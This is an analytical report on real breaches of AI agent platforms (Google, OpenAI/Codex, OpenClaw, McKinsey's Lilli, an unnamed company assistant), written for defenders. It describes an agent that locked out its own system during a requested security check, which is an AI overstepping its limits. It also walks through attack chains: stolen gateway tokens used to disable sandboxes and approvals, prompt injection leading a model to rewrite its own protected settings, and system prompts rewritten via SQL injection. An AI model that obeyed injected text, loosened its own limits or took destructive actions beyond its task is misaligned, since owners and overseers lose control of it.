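The attacker's code ran under the shared environment's own account, without using any user's identity, and its messages reached the public under the name of whichever chatbot they were using. Google's authorisation check correctly let the developer edit that one agent, but the environment could not confine the change to it. Google could have confined it by giving each agent a separate environment. A file system that Code Blocks couldn't write to would have prevented this particular attack.

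Earlier flaws on Google's platforms also involved service identities. Tenable, a security company, found that some Dialogflow tools ran under a service identity with broad permissions, so a person allowed to edit tools could call other Google services they had not been given access to. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) records a similar flaw that let someone with editing rights on an agent's outside connections reach resources across the whole project. Google fixed it in February 2025. On Vertex AI, another Google agent platform, researchers at Unit 42 used an agent's default permissions to reach a customer's data and some of Google's own restricted source code. Google responded by documenting more explicitly how the platform uses accounts.

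A vendor might use service identities to avoid impersonation like that at ServiceNow. But when every request arrives under the service's name, the receiving system can't distinguish a junior developer's request from a project owner's. The platform must then check the person's rights before the service acts, or keep the service's permissions so narrow that it hardly matters who made the request.

### OpenAI: from a help forum to the code repository

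OpenAI's public help forum runs on Discourse, a widely used forum program, and let people sign in with their OpenAI accounts. Three researchers at the security startup Hacktron suspected that this sign-in could lead from the forum to something more valuable, and *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they tested the idea.

The researchers began on 23 July 2026 with the software that converts uploaded photos. One of its components had a memory flaw that its developers had fixed the year before. They hadn't labelled the change as a security fix, so the forum still ran a version without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 struggled to turn the flaw into a reliable attack. According to *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did* (Trent, 2026), Claude Opus 5, released on the evening of 24 July, produced a working attack in about three hours. By the next morning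 the researchers controlled the forum.

A separate flaw in OpenAI's sign-in system let whoever controlled OpenAI's forum take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in there, including employees, along with their access to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI has not publicly described this flaw, according to The Hacker News. OffSeq's *AI-Built Exploit and Sign-In Flaw Opened Path to Internal OpenAI Code* (2026), which summarises a SecurityWeek article, attributes it to sign-in tokens with excessive permissions. The forum only needed tokens that confirmed who somebody was, but these evidently also let their holder act as that person elsewhere.

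One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's GitHub organisation, where the company keeps its code. The researchers used that employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed change that others can accept or reject) in OpenAI's main internal repository, then stopped. OpenAI narrowed the tokens' permissions, cancelled the affected tokens and sessions, and confirmed the fix later that day, about 14 hours after the researchers' initial report. According to OffSeq, OpenAI's review found limited read access to descriptions of private repositories and to records of changes. The researchers believed they could also have reached Slack and email through connected accounts, but nobody has confirmed any access to Slack messages.

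Codex acted as the employee, and GitHub received the request over a connection the employee had set up themselves. The best place for another check was at ChatGPT, which should have refused the forum's token because it was issued for a different service. Requiring a fresh login before Codex used the GitHub connection would have added a second barrier. GitHub's settings could have only partly limited the damage. Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*, explains that GitHub can require reviews before anyone merges a change, but these rules don't restrict reading, and an app's permissions cover a whole repository. OpenAI's repository is a monorepo, a single repository for many projects, so an identity that can read one project's code can read the others' too.

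OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 for the sign-in flaw and noted that its bug bounty programme had explicitly excluded testing of the forum. The exclusion makes sense for a site that another company hosts, but the sign-in tokens placed the forum inside OpenAI's security boundary. The programme's scope therefore didn't match that boundary, much as Ray's documentation didn't match its users' networks.

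### Do agents amplify ordinary flaws?

AppOmni concludes from the ServiceNow case that "AI agents significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws". The company sells a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the case is good evidence for it. An attacker impersonating a user could only send one-way messages to a support desk without the agent, but could take full control of the platform with it.

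It is less clear how much of the difference came from the language model. An ordinary program that was reachable in the same way and had permission to create any record would have been nearly as dangerous. The agent contributed by accepting a plain request and filling in the identifier that the attacker couldn't see. That mattered because somebody would have had to design those two steps into a fixed workflow in advance. But most of the amplification came from ServiceNow's decision to ship an example agent with such a powerful tool.

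In the LangSmith case, the damage depended on which services the victim had connected. An older automation service that stores users' Gmail and Slack logins could fail in the same way, with no model involved. Agents probably make the problem more common, because people connect an assistant to more services to get more use out of it. This is a kind of amplification, but it comes from gathering many permissions behind one account.

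The Google flaw gives AppOmni's claim the least support. The attacker's code bypassed the model and sent its own text to the user. Shared environments that tenants can overwrite are dangerous on any platform that runs customers' code. The chatbot mattered mainly because the user was already in a conversation and inclined to trust the next message.

Trent argues that the OpenAI chain was an ordinary identity failure, which seems right about the cause. But the effect depended on Codex, because a ChatGPT account with nothing connected would have exposed conversations and not a code repository. Erik Avakian, a former state security chief whom Plumb interviewed, thinks a compromised coding agent is worse than a compromised login because it can find the important parts of a large codebase much faster than a person. The Hacktron researchers deliberately stopped before trying this, so their work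 doesn't test his claim.

The four cases are also a biased sample, because researchers are more likely to publish a flaw and give it a memorable name if an agent made it dramatically worse. The cases support a narrower version of AppOmni's claim, in which an ordinary flaw does more damage the more tools and connections the agent already has. Defenders can limit those tools and connections without waiting for better models. If ServiceNow's example agent had been able to create only help-desk tickets, the attacker who impersonated an administrator could have done nothing more with it.

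## The control gateway of a personal agent: OpenClaw, January to April 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer. The owner sends it requests through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can read files, run commands and write to other people. ServiceNow and Google operated the servers and installed the fixes for their customers, but no vendor does this for OpenClaw's users. The person who chats with the agent is usually also its administrator.

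*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for classifying agent platforms, traces OpenClaw to a weekend project by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and settled on OpenClaw two days later. In the next four days, it gained more than 60,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and researchers published a serious flaw in it.

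### What the gateway controls

The owner directs OpenClaw through its control gateway, a server program that keeps running in the background. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), the gateway authenticates callers, manages conversations, stores the configuration and runs the agent. It also sends commands to nodes, which are paired devices such as a phone or a second computer. A node may let the agent run commands, use a camera or read contacts.

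*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) explains that the gateway also tracks which commands are waiting for the owner's approval. The gateway's configuration determines whether the agent's commands run in a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to the machine) or directly on the host.

Programs connect to the gateway over WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. One of these programs is the Control UI, a web page for administering OpenClaw. A program logs in with a password or a token. By default the gateway listens only on loopback, the machine's network connection to itself, but many owners have opened theirs to the internet.

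### From a link to commands on the host

CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8, began with a link. The Control UI could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. It saved that address without checking it, connected at once and included the owner's stored token in its opening message. A link with the wrong address therefore sent the token to the attacker's server. Steinberger's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026), names the unchecked address and the automatic connection as the root cause. (OSV is Google's database of flaws in open-source software, and RCE stands for remote code execution.)

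Mav Levin, a researcher at the security company depthfirst, built the full attack after the company's automated code scan flagged the problem. In depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), Levin points out that each of the three operations is safe on its own. An owner may well want to point the page at a gateway on another machine, connecting automatically saves a click, and any client has to send its token to log in. The developers could see the danger only by considering all three together.

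If the victim's gateway was open to the internet, the attacker could now log in and read private messages or stored API keys. But most owners ran OpenClaw on loopback, where the attacker couldn't reach it even with a valid token. The sandbox and approval prompts were also still in place, and the attacker had not yet run any code.

Levin reached the loopback gateway through another flaw. The gateway didn't check which website a connection came from, so a script on the malicious page, running in the victim's browser, could connect to it on the same machine and log in with the stolen token.

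The token carried administrator rights, including rights over approvals, so the attacker could remove the approval requirement and move commands out of the sandbox. The script then told the gateway to run a command on the host. All this took milliseconds once the victim had opened the page, and the victim didn't have to type or approve anything. The gateway passed the command straight to the machine without involving the language model, so even a model that reliably refused harmful requests could not have stopped it.

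Version 2026.1.29, released on 30 January, requires the user to confirm a new gateway address before the Control UI connects. The update doesn't invalidate tokens an attacker has already copied, so depthfirst also advised owners to replace any token that might have leaked. In its 3 February assessment, included in the CVE record published by MITRE (2026), CISA listed only a proof of concept and rated the technical impact as total.

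### Why listening on loopback did not help

The victim's browser made both connections that the attack needed and, in the words of Steinberger's advisory, "acts as the bridge". The first connection sent the token to another computer, and a gateway that refuses incoming connections from other computers cannot control what a browser sends to them. The second used the token and came from the victim's own machine, from which a loopback service accepts connections.

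The attack on Ray through a developer's browser was harder than the one on OpenClaw, because the researchers needed DNS rebinding to get around the same-origin policy. Browsers don't apply that policy to WebSocket connections. Instead, they send a header naming the website that opened the connection, and the server has to decide whether to refuse it. OpenClaw's server ignored that header.

The confirmation prompt stopped the token from leaking, but a page in the owner's browser could still reach the gateway. In late February Oasis Security reported a separate flaw, CVE-2026-32025, that an attacker could exploit without a stolen token. By then the gateway checked which website had opened a connection when the client was the Control UI, but not when it was one of some other kinds of client. For loopback connections, it also set no limit on wrong passwords and paired new devices without asking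 the owner. In Oasis Security's laboratory, a script on a web page guessed hundreds of passwords per second, and the gateway did not log the failures. After a correct guess, the script could register itself as a trusted device and take control of the agent.

OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours. The gateway now checks the origin of every direct browser connection, limits failed password attempts from browsers even over loopback, and no longer pairs browser clients silently.

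Oasis Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access, called OpenClaw "trivially vulnerable to hijacking from any website the developer visits". The developers' advisory, listed in OSV as *OpenClaw's browser-origin WebSocket auth hardening gap could enable loopback password brute-force chains* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". It affected only owners who had chosen a guessable password instead of a token. The advisory's description fits the evidence better, since the same script would have failed against a long random token. But people do choose weak passwords, particularly for a program they believe only their own computer can reach.

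### Limits that the same token could change

The worst part of CVE-2026-25253 was arguably that the stolen token let an attacker both direct the agent and change the settings that limited it. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the sandbox or the approval system, because the token's holder could adjust both through the gateway.

At the kitchen-equipment wholesaler, this would be like letting the clerk who requests refunds also set the amount above which a supervisor must approve them. The rule would still catch a refund that the assistant proposed by mistake, but it would not stop a thief with the clerk's password, who would raise the limit first.

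The Hacker News (2026) asked Levin whether managing safety features through the API was an architectural limitation. Levin replied that the sandbox and approvals "were designed to contain malicious actions of an LLM", for example after prompt injection, and that users might wrongly expect them to contain this attack too. An owner who connects a work email account because the agent "always asks first" is relying on a setting that anyone with the token can change.

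OpenClaw's security guidance, however, assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator per gateway. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, anyone who authenticates as an operator is trusted, and approvals are meant to keep the agent to what that operator intends. OpenClaw advises people who don't trust one another to run separate gateways. On this view, the flaw in January was the token leak, and everything the token could do afterwards was by design.

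There is a reasonable case for this, since a single owner must be able to change the settings and may find a second password a nuisance. Approvals were also weaker in practice than they looked. Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft assessment that found most users let the agent repeat approved types of action without asking again. OpenClaw's documentation now describes running commands without prompts as the default for a single trusted operator.

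But this view assumes that whoever holds the token is the owner, and the token was easy to steal. The browser stored the token and sent it with every connection. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that remote changes to approval policy require a separate protocol with a higher level of trust. OpenClaw could, for instance, ask for confirmation on the owner's phone before loosening a limit. Owners rarely need to loosen limits, so the extra step would be little trouble. A thief could still have read the owner's messages, but could not have turned off the sandbox and approvals if the owner had enabled them.

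Splitting up the token's rights helps only if the gateway enforces the split. Li and colleagues describe two flaws where it failed to do so. In CVE-2026-22172, which has a severity score of 9.9, the gateway accepted a client's own claim to have administrator rights. CVE-2026-32922 let someone with a device-pairing token turn it into a full administrator token with one request. Both are authorisation failures, and narrower tokens would not have prevented either. OpenClaw has since added named roles that restrict what each teammate's connection can do, but it describes them as guardrails for collaboration and still recommends separate gateways for users who may be hostile.

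### Configuration that runs commands

Before version 2026.1.20, the gateway let a program on the same machine change some of its settings without authenticating (CVE-2026-25593). One setting named a program for the gateway to look up later. The gateway didn't handle that value safely, so an attacker could use it to run commands with the permissions of the gateway's account. OSV's *OpenClaw Affected by Unauthenticated Local RCE via WebSocket config.apply* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.4.

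A malicious program already running under the owner's account would have gained fairly little from this flaw, since it could run commands anyway. The flaw was more useful to a program with fewer rights, such as one in a restricted process or under another person's account on a shared computer. Such a program could gain all of the gateway's abilities by writing one setting.

Requiring a login for configuration changes fixes the missing check, but the unsafe handling of the value needs a separate fix. Without it, any account with permission to edit that setting can run commands, much as workflow editors could in Langflow. A settings field that looks like a file path may need the same protection as a command line.

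### When the agent edits its own settings

OpenClaw also gives the agent a tool for changing the gateway's configuration, so that the owner can request a change in chat. Only the owner's sessions have this tool, but in those sessions the model may also read web pages and emails written by strangers, and instructions hidden in them could lead it to use the tool. The developers therefore added a guard that rejects the tool's changes to settings reserved for the operator.

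GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) reproduces a GitHub advisory on this guard, GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc. The guard did not cover several protected settings, including the sandbox policy, the choice of plugins, the gateway's own authentication and encryption, the list of MCP servers, and restrictions on network and file access. A prompt-injected model could change any of these, and the change would remain after the conversation ended. An attacker could therefore use an email to alter the administrative interface without connecting to the gateway.

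The advisory's text rates the severity as medium, but its score of 7.1 is in the high range. The medium rating is partly justified, because the attacker must get hostile text into the input of a model that has the tool, and the model must follow it. However, owners use a personal agent largely to read what other people have written, so the first condition is easy to meet.

Version 2026.4.20 extended the guard, but it needed another repair in version 2026.4.23. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the developers had maintained a list of forbidden settings by hand, and the list had not kept up as the configuration grew. The model could still change settings that affected command execution, network traffic, credential forwarding and the operator's policies.

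The developers replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. The agent can now change some prompt and model settings and the rules for when it responds to a mention in a group chat. The guard rejects changes to any other setting. The agent therefore cannot change a new setting until somebody permits it, whereas under the old list it could do so until somebody noticed the danger.

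OpenClaw's advisory states that "the model/agent is not a trusted principal", so the gateway should not let the model set its own limits. The project therefore counts it as a flaw when the model loosens those limits, but not when the holder of the operator's token does. This is consistent with its trust model, though it means that the April fix gave no protection against someone who stole a token, because they do not go through the agent's tool.

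An agent can also damage a system's configuration without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a user who asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent changed firewall rules and stopped services until nobody could reach the system. Each step seemed justified when the agent took it. The list of permitted settings would not have prevented this, because firewall rules belong to the host and not to the gateway's configuration. Approval prompts for such commands might have prevented it if the user had read them.

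### The attacker that *Taming OpenClaw* leaves out

Deng and colleagues examine threats across five stages of an agent's work, from loading its plugins to carrying out actions. The attackers they consider may plant hostile text in a web page, distribute a malicious plugin, or misuse a legitimate account on a shared system. They assume no attacker can bypass the host's cryptographic authentication or compromise the trusted core, which includes the agent's kernel and the operating system.

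This is a sensible way to isolate the problems that come from the model. But CVE-2026-25253 gave an attacker a real operator's token, and CVE-2026-25593 let a local program skip authentication. Some of the defences that Deng and colleagues discuss would have little effect on either. One defence checks that the agent's planned actions match the user's intentions. If an intruder has logged in as the operator, the system treats the intruder's instructions as the user's, and the check passes. Defenders need both kinds of analysis, and a count of OpenClaw's advisories suggests that the part Deng and colleagues set aside is large.

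### What 470 advisories show

Suwansathit and colleagues studied 470 security advisories that researchers filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. They sorted the advisories into ten categories by the part of the system an attacker would touch, and mapped those parts to the stages of an attack. For representative cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix.

The gateway's WebSocket interface accounted for 121 advisories, or 25.7% of the total, more than any other part. It also had the most critical advisories (seven) and the most high-severity ones (47). The connections to messaging apps came next with 119 advisories, followed by the filter that decides which commands may run, with 77. The gateway's share had grown since February, when it accounted for 40 of the 190 advisories in an earlier snapshot, or 21.1%.

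These counts partly reflect where people looked. A coordinated audit produced the first 73 advisories, and researchers filed another 150 in the second half of February, while developers were still merging the earlier fixes. One mistake can also generate many advisories. Thirteen of the messaging-app advisories, for instance, arose because OpenClaw recognised approved senders by a display name or username, which people can change, instead of by a permanent account number. Every other component connects through the gateway, which is a better reason to secure it than its exact share of the advisories.

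The study's main example shows how several flaws could form a compromise path that began with the model:

1. An attacker gets the model to call a tool that accepts a gateway address.
2. OpenClaw connects to the attacker's server and sends its token.
3. The attacker uses the token to log in to the real gateway as an operator.
4. The attacker changes the rules on which commands need approval.
5. The agent runs a command that those rules would previously have stopped.

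Each component relied on a check that no other component made. For example, the code that opened connections accepted any address from the tool, and the gateway let operators who could run commands also change the approval rules for those commands. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that fixing such flaws one layer at a time leaves room for new combinations of them. They propose a shared check that considers who started a request and whether that party may perform the final action.

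The argument is convincing, but the study's references don't quite match the advisories. The study cites the advisory for CVE-2026-25253, the Control UI flaw, for the tool that accepted any address, but the code change it analyses belongs to CVE-2026-26322, as OSV's *OpenClaw Gateway tool allowed unrestricted gatewayUrl override* (2026) shows. The study also describes an operator rewriting the approval rules, but the advisory it cites for this step, GCVE's *OpenClaw Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Node Invoke Approval Bypass* (2026), concerns a client that bypassed approval by supplying internal fields in its request, without changing any rules.

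Li and colleagues make a similar mistake. They use the number CVE-2026-25253 and the name ClawJacked for a mixture of the January token theft and the password guessing that Oasis Security reported in February. This could mislead a security team, because an owner who installed the version that fixed CVE-2026-25253 would still have been vulnerable to password guessing. The advisories separate the four flaws as follows.

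| Flaw | Check that failed | What the attacker needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 | The Control UI did not confirm a gateway address taken from a link | An owner who had logged in to the Control UI and opened a malicious page or link | 2026.1.29 |
| CVE-2026-26322 | An agent tool accepted almost any gateway address | A way to trigger the tool | 2026.2.14 |
| CVE-2026-28466 | The gateway accepted internal approval fields from clients | A valid gateway credential | 2026.2.14 |
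| CVE-2026-32025 | The gateway did not apply its origin check and password limit to some browser connections | An owner who opened a malicious page and had a guessable password | 2026.2.25 |

The advisories also make the study's attack path look less dramatic. Suwansathit and colleagues call it a complete route to running code without authentication, built from flaws of moderate or high severity. According to the advisory for CVE-2026-26322, usually only authenticated operators or trusted automation can trigger the tool, and the normal result is a failed connection. By the study's reasoning, a failed connection would be enough, because OpenClaw sends the token in its opening message. An outsider would still have to influence the agent's tool calls, which is plausible for an agent that reads strangers' messages but isn't guaranteed. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.14* (2026) scores CVE-2026-28466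 at 9.4, so at least one of the flaws that the study cites for this path was critical by itself.

Levin's attack in January is a clearer example of lesser flaws adding up. The leaked token was of limited use against a gateway on loopback unless the attacker could also exploit the missing origin check, which itself was of limited use without a token. With both, the attacker could use the token's broad rights to run commands on the host.

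### What the agent does when an attacker asks

An intruder who has logged in to a gateway can also tell the agent what to do. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents carry out hostile instructions. The paper tested OpenClaw and five commercial products based on it: KimiClaw from Moonshot AI, ArkClaw from Volcano Engine, QClaw from Tencent, AutoClaw from Zhipu AI and MaxClaw from MiniMax. Its 205 test cases covered 13 categories, modelled on the stages in MITRE ATT&CK. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, rounded to whole numbers.

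| Category | OpenClaw | KimiClaw | ArkClaw | QClaw | AutoClaw | MaxClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying a target) | 71 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 93 | 50 |
| Resource development (preparing accounts, keys or servers) | 0 | 57 | 0 | 57 | 71 | 0 |
| Initial access | 18 | 27 | 9 | 27 | 64 | 0 |
| Execution of malicious code | 0 | 50 | 58 | 33 | 42 | 17 |
| Persistence (keeping access after a restart) | 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
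| Privilege escalation | 20 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 10 |
| Defence evasion | 14 | 29 | 36 | 36 | 57 | 18 |
| Credential access | 0 | 14 | 21 | 86 | 57 | 7 |
| Discovery (mapping the machine and network) | 55 | 69 | 76 | 83 | 76 | 48 |
| Lateral movement (reaching other machines) | 8 | 67 | 8 | 67 | 25 | 0 |
| Collection of sensitive data | 9 | 27 | 27 | 55 | 27 | 9 |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 80 | 13 | 0 |
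| Impact (damaging systems or data) | 20 | 33 | 20 | 13 | 27 | 13 |
| Overall | 19 | 41 | 30 | 55 | 50 | 16 |

Attackers succeeded most often at either reconnaissance or discovery, depending on the agent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to requests that have both innocent and hostile uses. For example, an administrator fixing a fault may also ask which services are running on a network. The agents refused more often when a request was plainly destructive or aimed at well-known password files, and less often when it sought passwords left in command histories and ordinary configuration files.

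The researchers describe a "risk funnel", in which agents are most exposed early in an attack and block more in the later stages. They also argue that early successes make later stages easier. That is likely in a real attack, but the table reports a separate success rate for each category, so it doesn't measure how much one success contributes to the next. Some categories are also small. OpenClaw's 71% in reconnaissance is 10 of 14 cases, so one more refusal would have lowered it by seven points.

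The overall scores don't rank the platforms fairly, because the products used different language models. The OpenClaw results in the table come from GPT-5.4 mini, while QClaw used Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw used GLM-4.6V. OpenClaw and KimiClaw can be compared more fairly when both run Kimi K2.5. With that model, lateral movement succeeded in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on KimiClaw, and resource development succeeded in 14% of cases on OpenClaw and 57% on KimiClaw. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps to the software around the model, including how readily it continues a task over many steps.

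Other attacks succeeded more often on OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 than on KimiClaw. Exfiltration succeeded in 20% of cases on OpenClaw and in none on KimiClaw, and credential access succeeded twice as often on OpenClaw. This may be partly because KimiClaw's web page blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms before they reach the agent. An intruder connected directly to the gateway behind that page would bypass the filter.

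An attacker with an operator's token can succeed at least as often as these rates show, because the model's refusals don't protect the owner from someone who can bypass the model. OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini carried out none of the test cases for executing malicious code, but Levin's attack ran a command on the host without going through a model.

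## Stored conversations and rewritable instructions: two company assistants in early 2026

An OpenClaw gateway usually serves one owner, while a company assistant may serve thousands of employees. The software behind a company assistant stores their conversations and uploaded files along with the assistant's system prompt. In early 2026 researchers broke into two such assistants without tricking a language model. One belonged to the consulting firm McKinsey and the other to a large organisation that the researchers have not named.

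### How CodeWall got into Lilli

McKinsey launched its internal assistant, Lilli, in 2023. Consultants use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, more than 70% of the firm's roughly 43,000 employees use Lilli and send it over 500,000 prompts a month. CodeWall is a start-up that sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, said he was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*.

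On 28 February 2026, CodeWall's AI agent found that anyone on the internet could read the documentation for Lilli's API. The documentation described more than 200 endpoints, the functions that other programs can call. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those saved users' searches to the database.

That endpoint had an SQL injection flaw. Programs use SQL to send commands to many databases, and an injection flaw lets an outsider add to those commands. Lilli's developers had protected the search values in the standard way, by sending them separately from the command. But each value arrived with a field name, like the label beside a box on a form, and the endpoint inserted that name directly into the command.

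The standard protection doesn't cover the names of tables and columns, as D'Angelo points out in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, an analysis for the AI-testing company Promptfoo. Developers have to protect these names another way, usually by accepting only those on a fixed list. The mistake is easy to miss because, as Kiledjian notes in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), most security testing concentrates on values.

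The database's error messages repeated the field names, which revealed the flaw. After fifteen attempts the agent was receiving live data, and CodeWall reports that within two hours it could read and change the entire production database. The agent also exploited a missing authorisation check to read individual employees' search histories. The database accepted the agent's commands because they came from Lilli's own application, so the agent could read the data without an account, a login or a role check.

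CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. CodeWall says McKinsey secured all the unauthenticated endpoints the next day, blocked public access to the documentation and took a development environment offline. CodeWall published its post on 9 March, after confirming that McKinsey had fixed every reported issue.

### What the public record supports

CodeWall mainly reports 46.5 million chat messages stored as readable text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, and 95 configurations across 12 model types. It also lists 384,000 AI assistants, 94,000 workspaces, and 3.68 million passages from the documents that Lilli searches.

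McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms that there was a vulnerability and that the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher, or any other unauthorised party, had accessed client data or confidential client information. The statement neither confirms nor disputes CodeWall's figures.

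The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Kiledjian distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data the attacker opened and data the attacker took. CodeWall's figures mostly describe data that could have been reached, while McKinsey's statement concerns data that was opened. An agent can count 46.5 million messages without reading them. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples, so outsiders can't tell how many it read. It describes seeing an employee identifier, but that isn't client data. Still, consultants use Lilli to discuss client work, so anyone who read many of the messages would probably have seen some client information.

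The evidence that CodeWall accessed the files is weaker. The Financial Times reports that CodeWall obtained a list of file names, and that a person close to McKinsey said the files themselves were stored separately and "never at risk". CodeWall's post mentions direct download addresses, but CodeWall told the newspaper that its agent had stopped trying to access files. Nobody has publicly shown that a download worked. The names alone could be sensitive, since a file name can reveal a client or a planned merger.

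Some later accounts omit these distinctions. Iwry's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026), an article for the Wharton business school, lists 728,000 confidential files among what the agent gained access to. Iwry also writes that McKinsey found no access to client data "beyond the researcher's test", although McKinsey's statement that it had found no such access explicitly covered the researcher too.

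The number of prompts at risk is also uncertain. Both Iwry and Choda (2026), in *McKinsey AI Platform Hack 2026*, give it as 95. But CodeWall uses that figure for "configs", which it lists among findings from outside the database. CodeWall says separately that Lilli's system prompts were in the database that the agent could change, but doesn't say how many there were.

Choda points out that CodeWall does not say it altered any prompt. The vulnerable endpoint saved searches to the database, so its database account could certainly write to some tables, but only CodeWall has said that these included the ones holding the prompts.

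D'Angelo concludes that the public record supports the general outline of the incident but doesn't prove every count or step, which seems right. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, the account is unlikely to be entirely invented, though McKinsey has not endorsed the numbers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* is based on a single report, CodeWall's own. As of late September 2026, Choda had found no report of anyone else exploiting the flaw.

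### Why a database write can change the assistant

Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler keeps its system prompt as an entry in a database. When an administrator edits the prompt on the web page, the server checks the administrator's login and role, then saves the new text. The runtime reads that entry each time it assembles a prompt, so IT can change the assistant's instructions in a minute without a new software release.

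A software release usually goes through tests and a colleague's review, and leaves a record of what changed. An edit to a database entry skips all of that unless the company builds similar steps for it.

The login and role checks also can't stop an injection attack, because they run in the code behind the administrative page. The database checks only that a command comes from the application's account, which must be able to change the prompt for the administrative page to work. If the search function uses the same account and has an injection flaw, an attacker can rewrite the prompt through the search function without logging in as an administrator.

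According to CodeWall, an attacker with this access at McKinsey could have rewritten Lilli's instructions to skew its financial advice or remove the rules on what it refused to disclose. The attacker could also have made Lilli include confidential details in answers that consultants might then paste into client documents. These effects are plausible, but nobody tested them on Lilli.

A prompt edit has already changed the behaviour of a widely used chatbot. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that on 14 May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that somebody had circumvented the company's review process for such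 changes. xAI promised further checks on what its employees could modify, which suggests that an insider made the change, not an outside attacker.

Grok's users noticed quickly because the replies were so strange. A change that made a consultant's risk estimates slightly too optimistic would be much harder to spot.

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because a company may log changes to its database, keep earlier versions of its configuration or set alerts for unusual activity. However, a change history kept only by the administrative page would not record the edit, since the attacker never used that page.

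Stored settings other than the prompt also shape an assistant's answers. D'Angelo includes the rules that determine which documents an assistant retrieves and whose records it may use. An attacker who changed those rules could make Lilli draw on the wrong research, or include one employee's history in another's answer, without changing the system prompt.

### From an error page to the company directory

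Press coverage of Lilli prompted Rehme, Piontek and Marx, researchers at the consultancy Security Research Labs, to examine another organisation's assistant, which was open to the public. *We don't need to hack your AI Agent* describes what they found. They don't name the organisation, so nobody else has confirmed their account, whereas McKinsey partly confirmed CodeWall's.

The assistant's web page contained the address of the server behind it, which is common because the browser has to know where to send requests. The server used Django, a popular framework for building web applications, and its operators had left debug mode on. When a program fails in this mode, Django displays a detailed page about what the program was doing and the settings it was using. The page is meant to help developers, but on a public server anyone who can cause an error can see it.

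The error page listed every function the server offered, along with the assistant's system prompt and the administrator's username and password. According to the researchers, the password was on Wikipedia's list of the most common passwords.

The researchers used the password to log in to the administrative interface, which did not ask for a second factor and accepted connections from outside the organisation. The login check worked, but the password was now public. The researchers could read every conversation and open the files that users had uploaded. They could also create and delete accounts, change permission groups, and edit the settings that governed the agent's persona and behaviour. They could rewrite the assistant's instructions without an injection flaw, because the interface was designed to allow it.

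The interface also displayed the login tokens issued when staff signed in to the assistant through Microsoft Entra ID, the organisation's identity service. The platform had stored these tokens in readable form, and they were still valid. The researchers decoded one and found that it allowed its holder to look up the profile of any user in the organisation's directory, which held millions of accounts, including those of former employees. They confirmed this access with one request, which returned a complete profile.

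The permissions the researchers list allow reading, so their account doesn't show that an intruder could have changed the directory. Even so, the token could do far more than confirm who was signing in, much like the tokens OpenAI issued to its help forum. An administrator also has little reason to see a colleague's working token. If the platform had hidden the tokens or requested narrower permissions for them, the intrusion might not have gone beyond the assistant.

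The organisation has since fixed the problems. As with OpenClaw's leaked token, closing the leak doesn't disable credentials that were already copied, so an operator also has to change the password and cancel the tokens.

### What each intrusion exposed

| | Lilli | The unnamed organisation's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the intruder's authority | The application's own database permissions | The administrator's password |
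| Conversations | 46.5 million messages within reach, by CodeWall's count | Every conversation; the researchers give no number |
| Files | 728,000 file names; a person close to McKinsey denies any risk to the contents | All uploaded files |
| Instructions | Readable and, according to CodeWall, writable | Readable on the error page; agent settings editable by the administrator |
| Other systems | Records of files and messages sent to outside AI services | Valid tokens; one successful request to the company directory |

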